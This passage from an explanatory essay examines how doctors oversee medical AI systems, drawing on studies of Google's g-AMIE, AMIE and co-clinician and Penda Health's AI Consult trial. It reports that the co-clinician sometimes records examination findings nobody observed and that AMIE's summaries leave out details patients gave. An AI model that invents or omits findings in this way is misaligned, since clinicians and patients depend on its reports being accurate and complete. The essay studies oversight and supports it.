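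The tasks also differ in how firmly a doctor can hold an opinion. A physician who has just chosen option B on a multiple-choice question has committed to a definite answer, while a radiologist choosing between neighbouring categories on a mammogram can move one category without feeling that they have changed their mind. The mammogram study's ten correct suggestions in a row are also closer to a hospital's early experience with a good system than a session in which half of the advice is wrong.

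### One adviser, a complete case and no patient

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of diagnostic support have used static text or structured tasks. In a vignette, the doctor has the whole case and only the advice is wrong. A vignette about Ruth would have mentioned the tearing pain, and many doctors would probably have caught the error. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about errors that enter before the doctor starts reading, which a chain of agents is especially likely to pass on.

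Participants also had more time than many clinicians would. Physicians in Qazi's study had about twelve minutes per case, and those in Everett's took ten or eleven. But a doctor with a real patient can ask another question, repeat a test or call a colleague.

The absence of a patient could bias the results in either direction. Doctors may take less care when nobody can get hurt, or more care because researchers are watching. Participants could also become suspicious after the second or third planted error. In one trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared notes by doctors who had received material from a chatbot with notes by doctors who hadn't, and could hardly tell them apart. That makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show what those doctors would have done with a plausible mistake.

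No published experiment seems to have tested whether doctors resist wrong advice less when it comes as the consensus of several agents. Qazi's second trial comes closest, because it used a traffic light in which green stood for agreement among three models. But those models only rated a recommendation, and the trial did not compare their agreement with the confidence of one model. The six doctors in Kim and colleagues' study saw a joint decision by several agents, but no comparison group saw the same decision attributed to a single model. Bokov and colleagues had physicians rate reports from a panel of agents but did not study the effect on clinicians' own decisions.

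The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Doctors would record a first answer and then see the same wrong recommendation, labelled at random as the view of one model or the unanimous view of four agents. If doctors keep 65% of their right first answers against one model, as in the CORA study, detecting a fall to 50% would take about 170 decisions per group in which the doctor was right at first. The CORA study had 48 such decisions in all. The number needed would be somewhat higher than 170 because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. If each doctor saw three planted errors and was right beforehand about 70% of the time, each group would need at least 80 doctors. A third group could see the unanimous view next to the source evidence, to test whether the evidence helps doctors resist a wrong consensus.

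## Simulated consultations with a doctor's sign-off

Simulated consultations include the patient interview, which written cases leave out. An actor plays a patient from a script, a clinician or an AI system conducts the interview, and researchers compare the resulting note with the script. Google has used this method to test g-AMIE, probably the most fully described multi-agent system built around a checkpoint. AMIE is Google's research AI for medical conversations, and the "g" stands for "guardrailed".

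*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) separates the patient interview from the medical decision. Its AI system, g-AMIE, questions the patient by text chat and then drafts a diagnosis, a plan and a message. The patient receives none of this until a primary care doctor authorises it. The doctor doesn't have to be present for the interview and can review the case at any later time. This is prior approval, and it fits level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale because the message is ready to send.

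### Three agents and a review screen

g-AMIE's agents run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. The dialogue agent begins with a general history and updates a summary before each reply. Once it has enough for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions that should help tell them apart. Finally, it reads a summary back to the patient, asks whether anything is wrong or missing, and takes questions.

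The read-back also lets the patient check what the agent recorded. If Ruth's intake agent had read "central chest pressure, two hours" back to her, she might have mentioned the tearing pain again.

A guardrail agent screens every reply before the patient sees it. It looks for individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation (such as a drug, test or referral) tailored to that patient. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. It classified about 96% of conversation turns correctly when checked against medical students' labels. That figure may be slightly high, because agreement among the three students was 80% and the researchers based the labels on the two who agreed most often.

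After the interview, the note-writing agent produces a SOAP note, a standard format with four parts: Subjective (the patient's account), Objective (measurements and test results), Assessment (possible diagnoses with reasons) and Plan. It writes the first two parts, uses them and the transcript to write the other two, and then drafts the message to the patient. Ruth's later agents received only a summary, whereas this agent can still recover a detail from the transcript. Even so, an omission can affect the diagnosis. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

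The doctor reviews the case on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which Google designed with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit any part of the note and the message, and then sends either the message or a standard one that asks for a follow-up consultation.

### Sixty scenarios

Vedadi and colleagues ran a randomised study with 60 scenarios, half of which involved conditions that physician associates are expected to handle independently under UK guidance. Each scenario was played by text chat three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care doctor early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner (NP) or physician assistant (PA). Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold individual advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. More experienced doctors, with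 a median of 12 years in practice, then reviewed all the cases in the cockpit, and other doctors rated the results against an answer key. Neither group was told who had done the interview, although g-AMIE's much longer notes may have made its cases recognisable.

| Result | g-AMIE | NPs and PAs | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that followed the ban on individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
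| Interviews that definitely contained such advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Share of the key's next steps that the plan covered | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Reviewing doctor sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

A Gemini model scored the diagnoses and the coverage of next steps, but the doctors' ratings also favoured g-AMIE. One doctor judged whether each interview contained forbidden advice, and such judgements vary. The plans in all three groups covered well under half of the next steps in the answer key, so the reviewing doctors could have added many more.

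These results do not show that g-AMIE is better than clinicians, a point Stutz and Harris (2025) also make in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*. Google designed the workflow around what an AI system does well. Doctors learn to test diagnoses as they take a history and to tell patients what they think. These doctors had to withhold their conclusions and work by text chat, without training for the task. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians. The reviewing doctors had no special training either, so the same caution applies to the results on sign-off.

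### What the doctors' edits changed

The reviewing doctors mostly did not improve g-AMIE's draft diagnoses, and whether they improve the drafts is the most direct test of the checkpoint. Their edits failed to improve diagnostic quality in 93.3% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%, which works out at four cases improved, 13 made worse and 43 unchanged. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split between improved and worsened cases at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time.

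The reviewers helped more with the clinicians' drafts. They improved the diagnoses in 12 of the 60 cases from early-career doctors and in 10 of those from NPs and PAs. This matches the earlier calculation about error and review, but it could also be partly a statistical effect, because a highly rated draft has more room to fall than to rise.

Edits to g-AMIE's plans tended to make the recommended tests worse and the follow-up arrangements better. Overall, independent raters found no significant improvement in either the diagnoses or the plans.

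Across all three groups, the reviewing doctors believed that about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed a clinically significant change. But the independent raters judged the decision about g-AMIE's draft appropriate in only half of the cases, and in 43.3% they said the doctor had not edited the message appropriately. A hospital therefore can't treat a high rate of edits as evidence that its checkpoint works.

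Some useful edits may not show up in these ratings. Doctors often added advice about when to seek urgent care, which does not raise a diagnosis score. They also cut g-AMIE's reasons for its diagnoses to shorten the note, and raters may have preferred the longer version.

One published case shows that a review can have mixed effects. Amy Zhang, a fictional 47-year-old, had burning stomach pain and had vomited twice. When g-AMIE read back its summary and asked what it had missed, she mentioned that the vomit looked like coffee grounds, which can mean bleeding in the stomach. g-AMIE had not asked about this. The reviewing doctor approved a message that recommended an urgent endoscopy, and sensibly added that Zhang should go straight to hospital if the vomiting returned.

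But Amy had also said that she takes ibuprofen for headaches, and ibuprofen can cause ulcers and make them bleed. The summary that g-AMIE read back to her omitted her ibuprofen use. The approved message tells her to avoid spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol while she waits, but not ibuprofen. The doctor had the transcript on the same screen. Putting the source next to the summary, which seemed the best remedy for Ruth's case, does not guarantee that a reviewer will notice what the summary omitted.

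Vedadi and colleagues report that the doctors consistently corrected confabulations, meaning statements in the note with no basis in the conversation. This is encouraging, but it comes from a qualitative reading of the cases. The researchers planted no errors, so we can't tell what share of dangerous mistakes the doctors would have stopped. Sixty scenarios are also too few to study rare mistakes. If one draft in 100 contained a dangerous error, a study of this size would have a 55% chance of including none.

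A simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) did plant errors in a similar task. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, according to epocrates, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error. g-AMIE's reviewers might have done better because they had more information, including a transcript, and were told to act as if they were responsible for the outcome.

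The order in which the doctor and the AI work may matter too. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care doctors wrote plans, then revised them after reading an AI's recommendations. Their adherence to guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Of 200 plans, 51 moved up a quality tier and six moved down. The doctors also rejected some bad advice, such as a recommendation to start thyroid hormone before a confirmatory test. Together with the g-AMIE results, this suggests that doctors gained from moving towards the AI's plan but gained little from moving away from it.

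### Time and effort

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation. The time for full consultations comes from an earlier AMIE study with different doctors, and interviewing patients by typing is slow. Four of the 60 g-AMIE reviews also ended in a request for a follow-up. If each follow-up took as long as a full consultation, the saving would fall to about a third.

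In interviews afterwards, seven of the reviewing doctors described the editing as mentally demanding. They were trying to write one note that would work for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department. g-AMIE's cases also took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer.

Other studies suggest that good drafts may not always save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts for 24 cases as about equal to their own writing, but reviewing the drafts saved no time because they still had to verify everything. Errors in drafts can also add to doctors' work, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations on a patient portal. A doctor who compares every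 statement in a long note with the transcript may save very little time, so part of the 40% saving may depend on checking less thoroughly.

### Reviewing a patient the doctor has never met

A doctor who reviews a g-AMIE case can read everything the patient typed but cannot ask follow-up questions. The only alternative to sending the message is a new consultation. In interviews, the doctors said they wanted to be able to call the patient, schedule tests or arrange emergency care from the cockpit. They also said they would always need to verify some warning signs themselves. They approved 93.3% of the messages, but might have approved fewer if they could have made a quick phone call.

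The transcript is also limited by the questions g-AMIE asked. It covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each scenario, more than either group of clinicians (40.0% and 51.7%), and no good clinician would ask about all of them. But a reviewer will notice a missing question only by thinking of it independently. g-AMIE also often left the Objective section empty, and both groups of clinicians did better there. The NP or PA who interviewed Amy asked for her vital signs and whether she had seen any blood, and learned that her stools had sometimes been black and tarry, another sign of bleeding.

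A text chat also hides how the patient looks and sounds. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of AMIE on 100 scenarios by both video and text. It scored 83% on case-specific checklists by video and 75% by text, with the largest difference in observation and physical examination. Diagnostic accuracy was about the same, so a good written history may be enough to diagnose many patients. But the researchers did not design these scenarios to make a text interview fail, and the actors could describe their symptoms, while a real patient who is struggling to breathe may not think to type it.

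The delay before sign-off could itself be dangerous. After Amy described vomit that suggested bleeding, g-AMIE told her that a doctor would review the information and that she would get instructions by email. Telling her to go to hospital immediately would probably have counted as individual advice, which the guardrail agent is meant to remove. Ruth could not safely have waited for an email about her chest pain. A system like this needs an escalation rule that brings in a person at once, and probably an exception to the guardrail for emergencies. When Google tried AMIE with real patients, a physician watched each chat live and was ready to intervene, according to Google Research.

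### The AI co-clinician

In April 2026, Google DeepMind announced the AI co-clinician, a research system that talks with patients by live video. In *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician*, Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) propose "triadic care", in which AI agents help patients under their physician's authority. One agent, the Talker, converses with the patient. Another, the Planner, works in the background, tracking possible diagnoses and unanswered questions and correcting the Talker. Karthikesalingam and colleagues describe the Planner as a safeguard that keeps the Talker within safe clinical boundaries.

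*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf et al., 2026) tested the AI co-clinician on 20 scenarios in which resident doctors played the patients. The 120 consultations were split equally among the co-clinician, a version without the Planner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and three primary care physicians. Scores were lower in every area without the Planner, so it improved the consultations, but the scores don't show how often it would catch a dangerous statement by the Talker. Both agents are also built on Gemini, so they may miss some of the same errors.

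The AI co-clinician matched or beat the physicians in 68 of 140 comparisons, each covering one skill area in one scenario. It equalled them on triage, but the physicians did better on warning signs (86.7% against 66.7%), physical examination (73.2% against 51.5%) and treatment steps (88.3% against 69.2%). In a depression case, for example, the AI did not properly screen the patient for self-harm.

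The system sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had observed, such as sounds a doctor would need a stethoscope to hear. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion", because the model fills in findings one would expect from the case. A doctor who reads only the note cannot easily spot such a finding, because it fits the diagnosis. Shah and colleagues recommend that agents label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred. They also noticed that the physicians' fluency varied with their confidence about a condition, while the AI remained articulate even when it left out important questions. A supervisor used to hearing hesitation in a trainee's voice would not get that cue from the AI.

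The system that Nagda and colleagues tested in August adds a third agent, which watches and listens for clinical signs. The system scored 83% on the case checklists, compared with 68% for ten primary care physicians on video calls. It put the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases, compared with their 77%, and scored 74% on observation and examination, compared with their 47%. The two studies used different scenarios and doctors, so better AI does not explain all of the reversal since April. The physicians in the August study had to keep their cameras off, and many relied on questions instead of guiding the patient through an examination. The AI still made errors that a supervisor would want to catch. It sometimes failed to give advice about warning signs, and it did not notice when a patient demonstrated movements with the wrong knee.

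Neither video study included a doctor who watched the AI, reviewed its notes or could overrule it, so triadic care remains a proposal. By the earlier inequality, a supervising doctor who catches 35% of wrong diagnoses would improve a system with g-AMIE's 81.7% accuracy only if they wrongly changed fewer than about 7.8% of its correct ones. For a system with 91% accuracy, the limit is about 3.5%.

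## Trials with real patients in clinics

Simulated consultations leave out real illness and the pressures of a working clinic. In 2025, researchers tested one AI system at a practice in Boston and another at a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, both with patients who needed care. In Boston, a physician watched the AI interview each patient. In Nairobi, the AI read what the clinician typed during the visit and raised an alert when it detected a problem.

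### One physician for every chat

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE between April and November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Adults who had booked an urgent visit for a single problem chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history, gave the patient a summary to correct, and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The treating clinician was supposed to get the transcript and a summary in advance. One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them attended the visit.

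Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients what they might have before any doctor had approved it. The study therefore relied on live supervision. Each patient shared their screen over a video call, and one of seven trained internal medicine physicians watched with camera and microphone off. The supervisor had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- an immediate concern about harm to the patient or somebody else
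- significant emotional distress related to the AI
- a potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to end the session

After the chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats but made remarks to three patients. One supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced in October that the journal had published the study. The count of remarks seems to have changed by then, because *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports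 that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

### What no stops in 100 chats can show

Suppose that each chat needs to be stopped with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* chats needs it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a rate is compatible with the result if it would produce no stops at least 5% of the time, so the highest compatible rate solves

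(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100 chats it gives 3%, close to the exact answer of 2.95%.

The true rate may be much lower, but 100 chats are too few to show that. The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and if 3% of those patients had chats that needed stopping, that would be about 44 chats. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, the researchers would have needed about 3,000 chats in a row without a stop.

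Even the 3% limit assumes that the supervisors noticed every chat they should have stopped. If they noticed only half, up to about 6% of chats could have needed stopping. The limit also depends on how the supervisors classified what they saw. The supervisor who asked about emergency symptoms could arguably have stopped that chat for potential clinical harm, and one stop in 100 chats would have raised the limit to 4.7%. The supervisors' remarks may better indicate how often AMIE needed help. Three remarks in 100 chats are compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 8%, and six with a rate of up to roughly 12%.

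The patients were also at lower risk than many who would use such a system. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care, so Ruth, with her chest pain, could not have taken part. The study also excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. No participant went from the chat to emergency care, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet studied how AMIE handles that situation with real patients.

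The screening also missed a few ineligible patients. Two chats had to end because the patient wanted to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem, although the chart gave another reason for the visit. Any clinic that limits an AI system to certain complaints should expect such cases and needs a way to catch them that doesn't depend on a physician watching the chat.

### The cost of watching

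All seven supervisors gave interviews after the study. Much of the work they described was technical, such as helping patients with logins, microphone permissions and screen sharing. Some older patients typed slowly or had long medication lists. Once a chat started, it mostly ran by itself while the supervisors observed. They considered AMIE thorough and about as good as a resident, a doctor still in specialist training. But they worried about urgent cases, about patients whose health anxiety the AI might reinforce, and about doctors who might fixate on its first suggestion.

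Brodeur and colleagues call this arrangement a possible gold standard for safety, but concede that it is resource-intensive. If a chat takes half an hour of a physician's time, including the login and the conversation afterwards, and 3% of chats need stopping, the clinic pays for about 17 hours of physician time per stop. If only 1 in 1,000 needs stopping, it pays for 500 hours. Bainbridge's argument implies that a physician could not stay attentive through so many uneventful chats. Live supervision therefore becomes more expensive per stop, and probably less reliable, as the AI improves. It makes sense for the first hundred or perhaps the first few thousand patients, but I doubt any clinic could afford it as routine care, since a physician who has to watch the whole interview could conduct it instead.

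Other services have tried less demanding forms of physician oversight. At Alan Health, a physician rates each reply from the company's chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. That is soon enough to correct a wrong surgery date but might be too late for a missed emergency. It is still far better than the days a patient may wait for an appointment.

Another option is to call a physician only when the AI is unsure, but the Boston data give reason for caution. AMIE kept a running list of diagnoses with a probability for each, and Brodeur and colleagues used another Gemini model to analyse how the list changed during the chat. AMIE's confidence rose during the chat whether or not the final list was right, and higher confidence was not associated with better accuracy. An escalation rule based on this confidence would probably not have identified the patients whose diagnosis AMIE had missed. Rules based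 on symptoms, such as any mention of chest pain, look more promising.

### When the clinician hasn't read the transcript

The visit was another check on AMIE, because a clinician who had read the transcript could correct AMIE's work in person. But clinicians returned surveys for only 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those (27%) they said they had not had a chance to review the material. The share for all 98 visits could be anywhere from 16% to 55%, depending on how often clinicians reviewed the material for the other 38.

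AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it to the clinician. Better software should fix most of this. Some clinicians also found it inefficient to receive the material outside the time they set aside for preparing visits. When a resident saw the patient, only the resident received the transcript, not the supervising senior doctor.

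Clinicians who had read the material found it helpful in 33 of 44 cases, and in 25 they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit. It is hard to tell whether those changes were improvements. AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis for 55 of the 98 patients (56%), and its full list of up to seven suggestions included the final diagnosis for 88 (90%). A doctor who considered only the first suggestion would therefore have started with the wrong diagnosis for almost half the patients.

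The accuracy figures may also be slightly too high. The researchers took each final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later. For 52 patients, the diagnosis relied on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and that clinician may have read AMIE's list before deciding. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients, but it was still high for the 46 patients with a test-confirmed diagnosis.

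### AI Consult in Nairobi

The Nairobi study is much larger and has a comparison group. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a trial in 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private Kenyan network. Clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025.

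Each time the officer finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the clinical notes or the medications, AI Consult automatically sends the entries so far to GPT-4o and shows a coloured light. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must view and acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes every decision.

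The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer didn't. A panel of physicians attributed no serious adverse events to the tool. By the rule of three, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about one in 1,600 patients, assuming the panel would have recognised them.

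Patients in the tool group did slightly worse before adjustment, with an odds ratio of 1.08. But the adjusted odds ratio is 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which suggests fewer failures with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the likely reason is that the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If failures were more common at the clinics that supplied more of the tool group, the difference between clinics would make the tool look worse in the unadjusted comparison.

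A made-up example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. The trial's statistical model adjusts for differences between clinics and between individual officers, so the adjusted figure is fairer.

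The result still doesn't show a benefit, since the interval includes 1. In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimated effect was favourable at 14 of the 16 clinics, but some of this agreement comes from the method, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### Better notes and similar prescriptions

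The tool improved what officers wrote. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it for the recorded diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan, and 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes.

Some of this improvement may exist only in the record, because officers could copy parts of the tool's suggestions into their notes. The researchers found little change in the specific decisions they measured. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Treatment for high blood pressure and malaria didn't clearly differ either. These groups were small, so the trial could have missed modest effects.

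### One thousand red alerts

The trial's most useful evidence on oversight comes from a review of 1,000 red alerts. Experts rated 91.8% of the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. They judged that officers followed 19.5% of the advice fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and that 71.6% of these responses were unjustified.

That last figure could mean that officers ignored good advice or that they accepted bad advice, which would call for opposite remedies. The flow diagram published with the trial makes it possible to separate the two:

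| Experts' view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) | 42 |

Officers failed to follow good advice fully far more often than they followed unsafe advice even in part (738 alerts against 25). So at most 25 of the 716 unjustified responses were cases of accepting unsafe advice, and at least 634 were failures to act fully on good advice. The minimum of 634 assumes that as many unjustified responses as possible belonged to the table's other rows.

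This is mostly because there was so little unsafe advice to accept. Officers fully followed unsafe advice about as often as good advice (21% and 20%), but they rejected it outright more often (40% and 22%), which suggests some ability to tell unsafe advice from good. With only 42 unsafe alerts, the true rejection rate for unsafe advice could easily be anywhere from 26% to 57%.

The officers may have had good reasons that the experts couldn't see. The experts couldn't know that a patient had refused a test or could not afford it unless the officer had written it down. The officers also had little time, with a median visit of 11 minutes. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians accepted 64% of the corrections they needed, but they only had to change an answer on a screen. An officer who follows an alert may have to examine the patient again, order a test, or take back something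 they have just said.

The review also covers only alerts that appeared, so it can't show how often the light was green when the officer's plan was wrong, or whether officers checked less carefully because they expected a warning. AI Consult receives only what the officer types. It can flag missing information, but Penda had set a lenient threshold for gaps in the patient's history because early versions raised too many alerts about them. An officer who recorded Ruth's "central chest pressure" without asking how it began might well have seen a green light.

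### Coaching and the earlier study

An earlier study of the same tool looks more favourable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025, with about half of the officers using AI Consult. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

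The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. In both, experts who read the notes judged diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool, but neither study found a clear difference in how patients fared. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool said in a follow-up call that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

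Errors in the notes were also much more common than treatment failures. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 55% of visits without the tool, while treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the later trial. Most of these errors evidently caused no harm that showed up within two weeks. If every failure came from a treatment error and the tool prevented 13% of them, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. A trial designed like the later one would need roughly 130,000 patients to detect that reliably. Agweyu and colleagues had planned that trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%.

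Coaching matters to whether officers act on the alerts at all. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last check of at least one part of the record was still red. The software also ran silently in visits by officers without the tool, so Penda could calculate the rate for them too. In February 2025, when officers had received training but no coaching, those who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who didn't, although Penda's own reviewers found most of the alerts to be good.

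Penda then began actively promoting the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used it, and managers coached officers individually. Each officer saw their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their peers' rates. Some officers had been writing their notes after the patient left for the pharmacy, so coaches taught them to write during the visit, while an alert could still affect the patient's care. Korom and colleagues report that the left-in-red rate then fell substantially and that the tool's effect on errors grew.

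The first study can't prove that coaching was the cause, since every officer with the tool was exposed to coaching and the officers were also gaining experience. Penda also fixed technical problems, including slow responses, during the first month. But the later trial is consistent with coaching being the cause. It added no incentives to use the tool, and officers fully followed only a fifth of the good red alerts. Penda employed little more than 100 clinical officers and the trial began four days after the first study ended, so many of the officers working without the tool had probably used it shortly before. They may have remembered some of what they learned from it, which would make the tool look less effective.

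Officers who are coached to follow alerts will also follow the bad ones. If officers had fully followed all 1,000 alerts in the trial, they would have acted fully on 738 more pieces of good advice and 33 more of unsafe advice. The benefit would outweigh the harm unless the average piece of unsafe advice does more than about 22 times as much harm as the average piece of good advice does good. An officer can also clear a red light by changing the notes without changing the care, so a clinic that ranks its staff by this rate should check some of the visits behind it.

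Penda first considered running the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, officers had usually explained the next steps by then and were uncomfortable taking them back, so Penda moved the check to the moment the officer finished each field. Doctors would probably be just as reluctant to change an agent's plan if a hospital asked them to approve it after the patient had heard it.

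### What carries over to several agents

Neither system used multiple agents. The Boston version of AMIE was a single agent that moved through five phases of a conversation, with different instructions for each, and kept its own running summary. AI Consult made separate calls to one model. These trials therefore can't show how often information gets lost between agents, or whether clinicians would defer more to several agents that agree than to one.

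Officers who neglected the AI's alerts in Nairobi might accept its advice too readily under a different design. An officer who ignores a red alert keeps their own plan, so a rushed officer tends to miss the AI's good advice. With a draft order like Ruth's, agreeing takes the least work, so the same haste would let the agents' errors through. Hospitals should be careful about reading the trial as evidence that clinicians are too sceptical of AI, because it tested a design in which ignoring the AI was the easy choice.

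A randomised study across the United States may provide better evidence on patient-facing AI. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced in February that Google would run the study with Included Health, a company that provides care online. It will compare Google's conversational AI with standard practice for patients who consent, but it still needed ethics board approval when it was announced. As of early December 2026, Google does not appear to have published results or said whether recruitment has begun.

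The announcement doesn't specify whether the system will consist of several agents or how clinicians will supervise it. The type of supervision will affect what the study can show about safety. If a physician watches every consultation, researchers can count the times a person needed to intervene, as in Boston, but they will learn little about how the system performs in a service that can't afford that supervision. If physicians review only some consultations, the study will be closer to routine care, but researchers will need another way to find errors that nobody saw.

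## Alerts and oversight in hospitals that already use AI

The trials in Boston and Nairobi followed new tools for a few months, but hospitals have supervised the output of patient-monitoring systems for much longer. Sepsis alerts are among the best-studied examples. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment improves a patient's chances, so many hospitals run software that keeps recalculating each patient's risk from the electronic record and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. A clinician then decides what to do, which puts these systems at level A1 on Liu and Liu's scale.

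### Two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers led by Andrew Wong published an external validation, a test on new patients by people other than the developer. The model identified 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025). Staff therefore received about seven false alerts for every true one.

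Results also varied between hospitals. A standard measure of such models is the AUROC, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the first Epic model found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. One suspected weakness is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order gives the doctor little new information.

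Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it to its own past patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new model outperformed the old one at every site and threshold. Its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before a clinician showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture.

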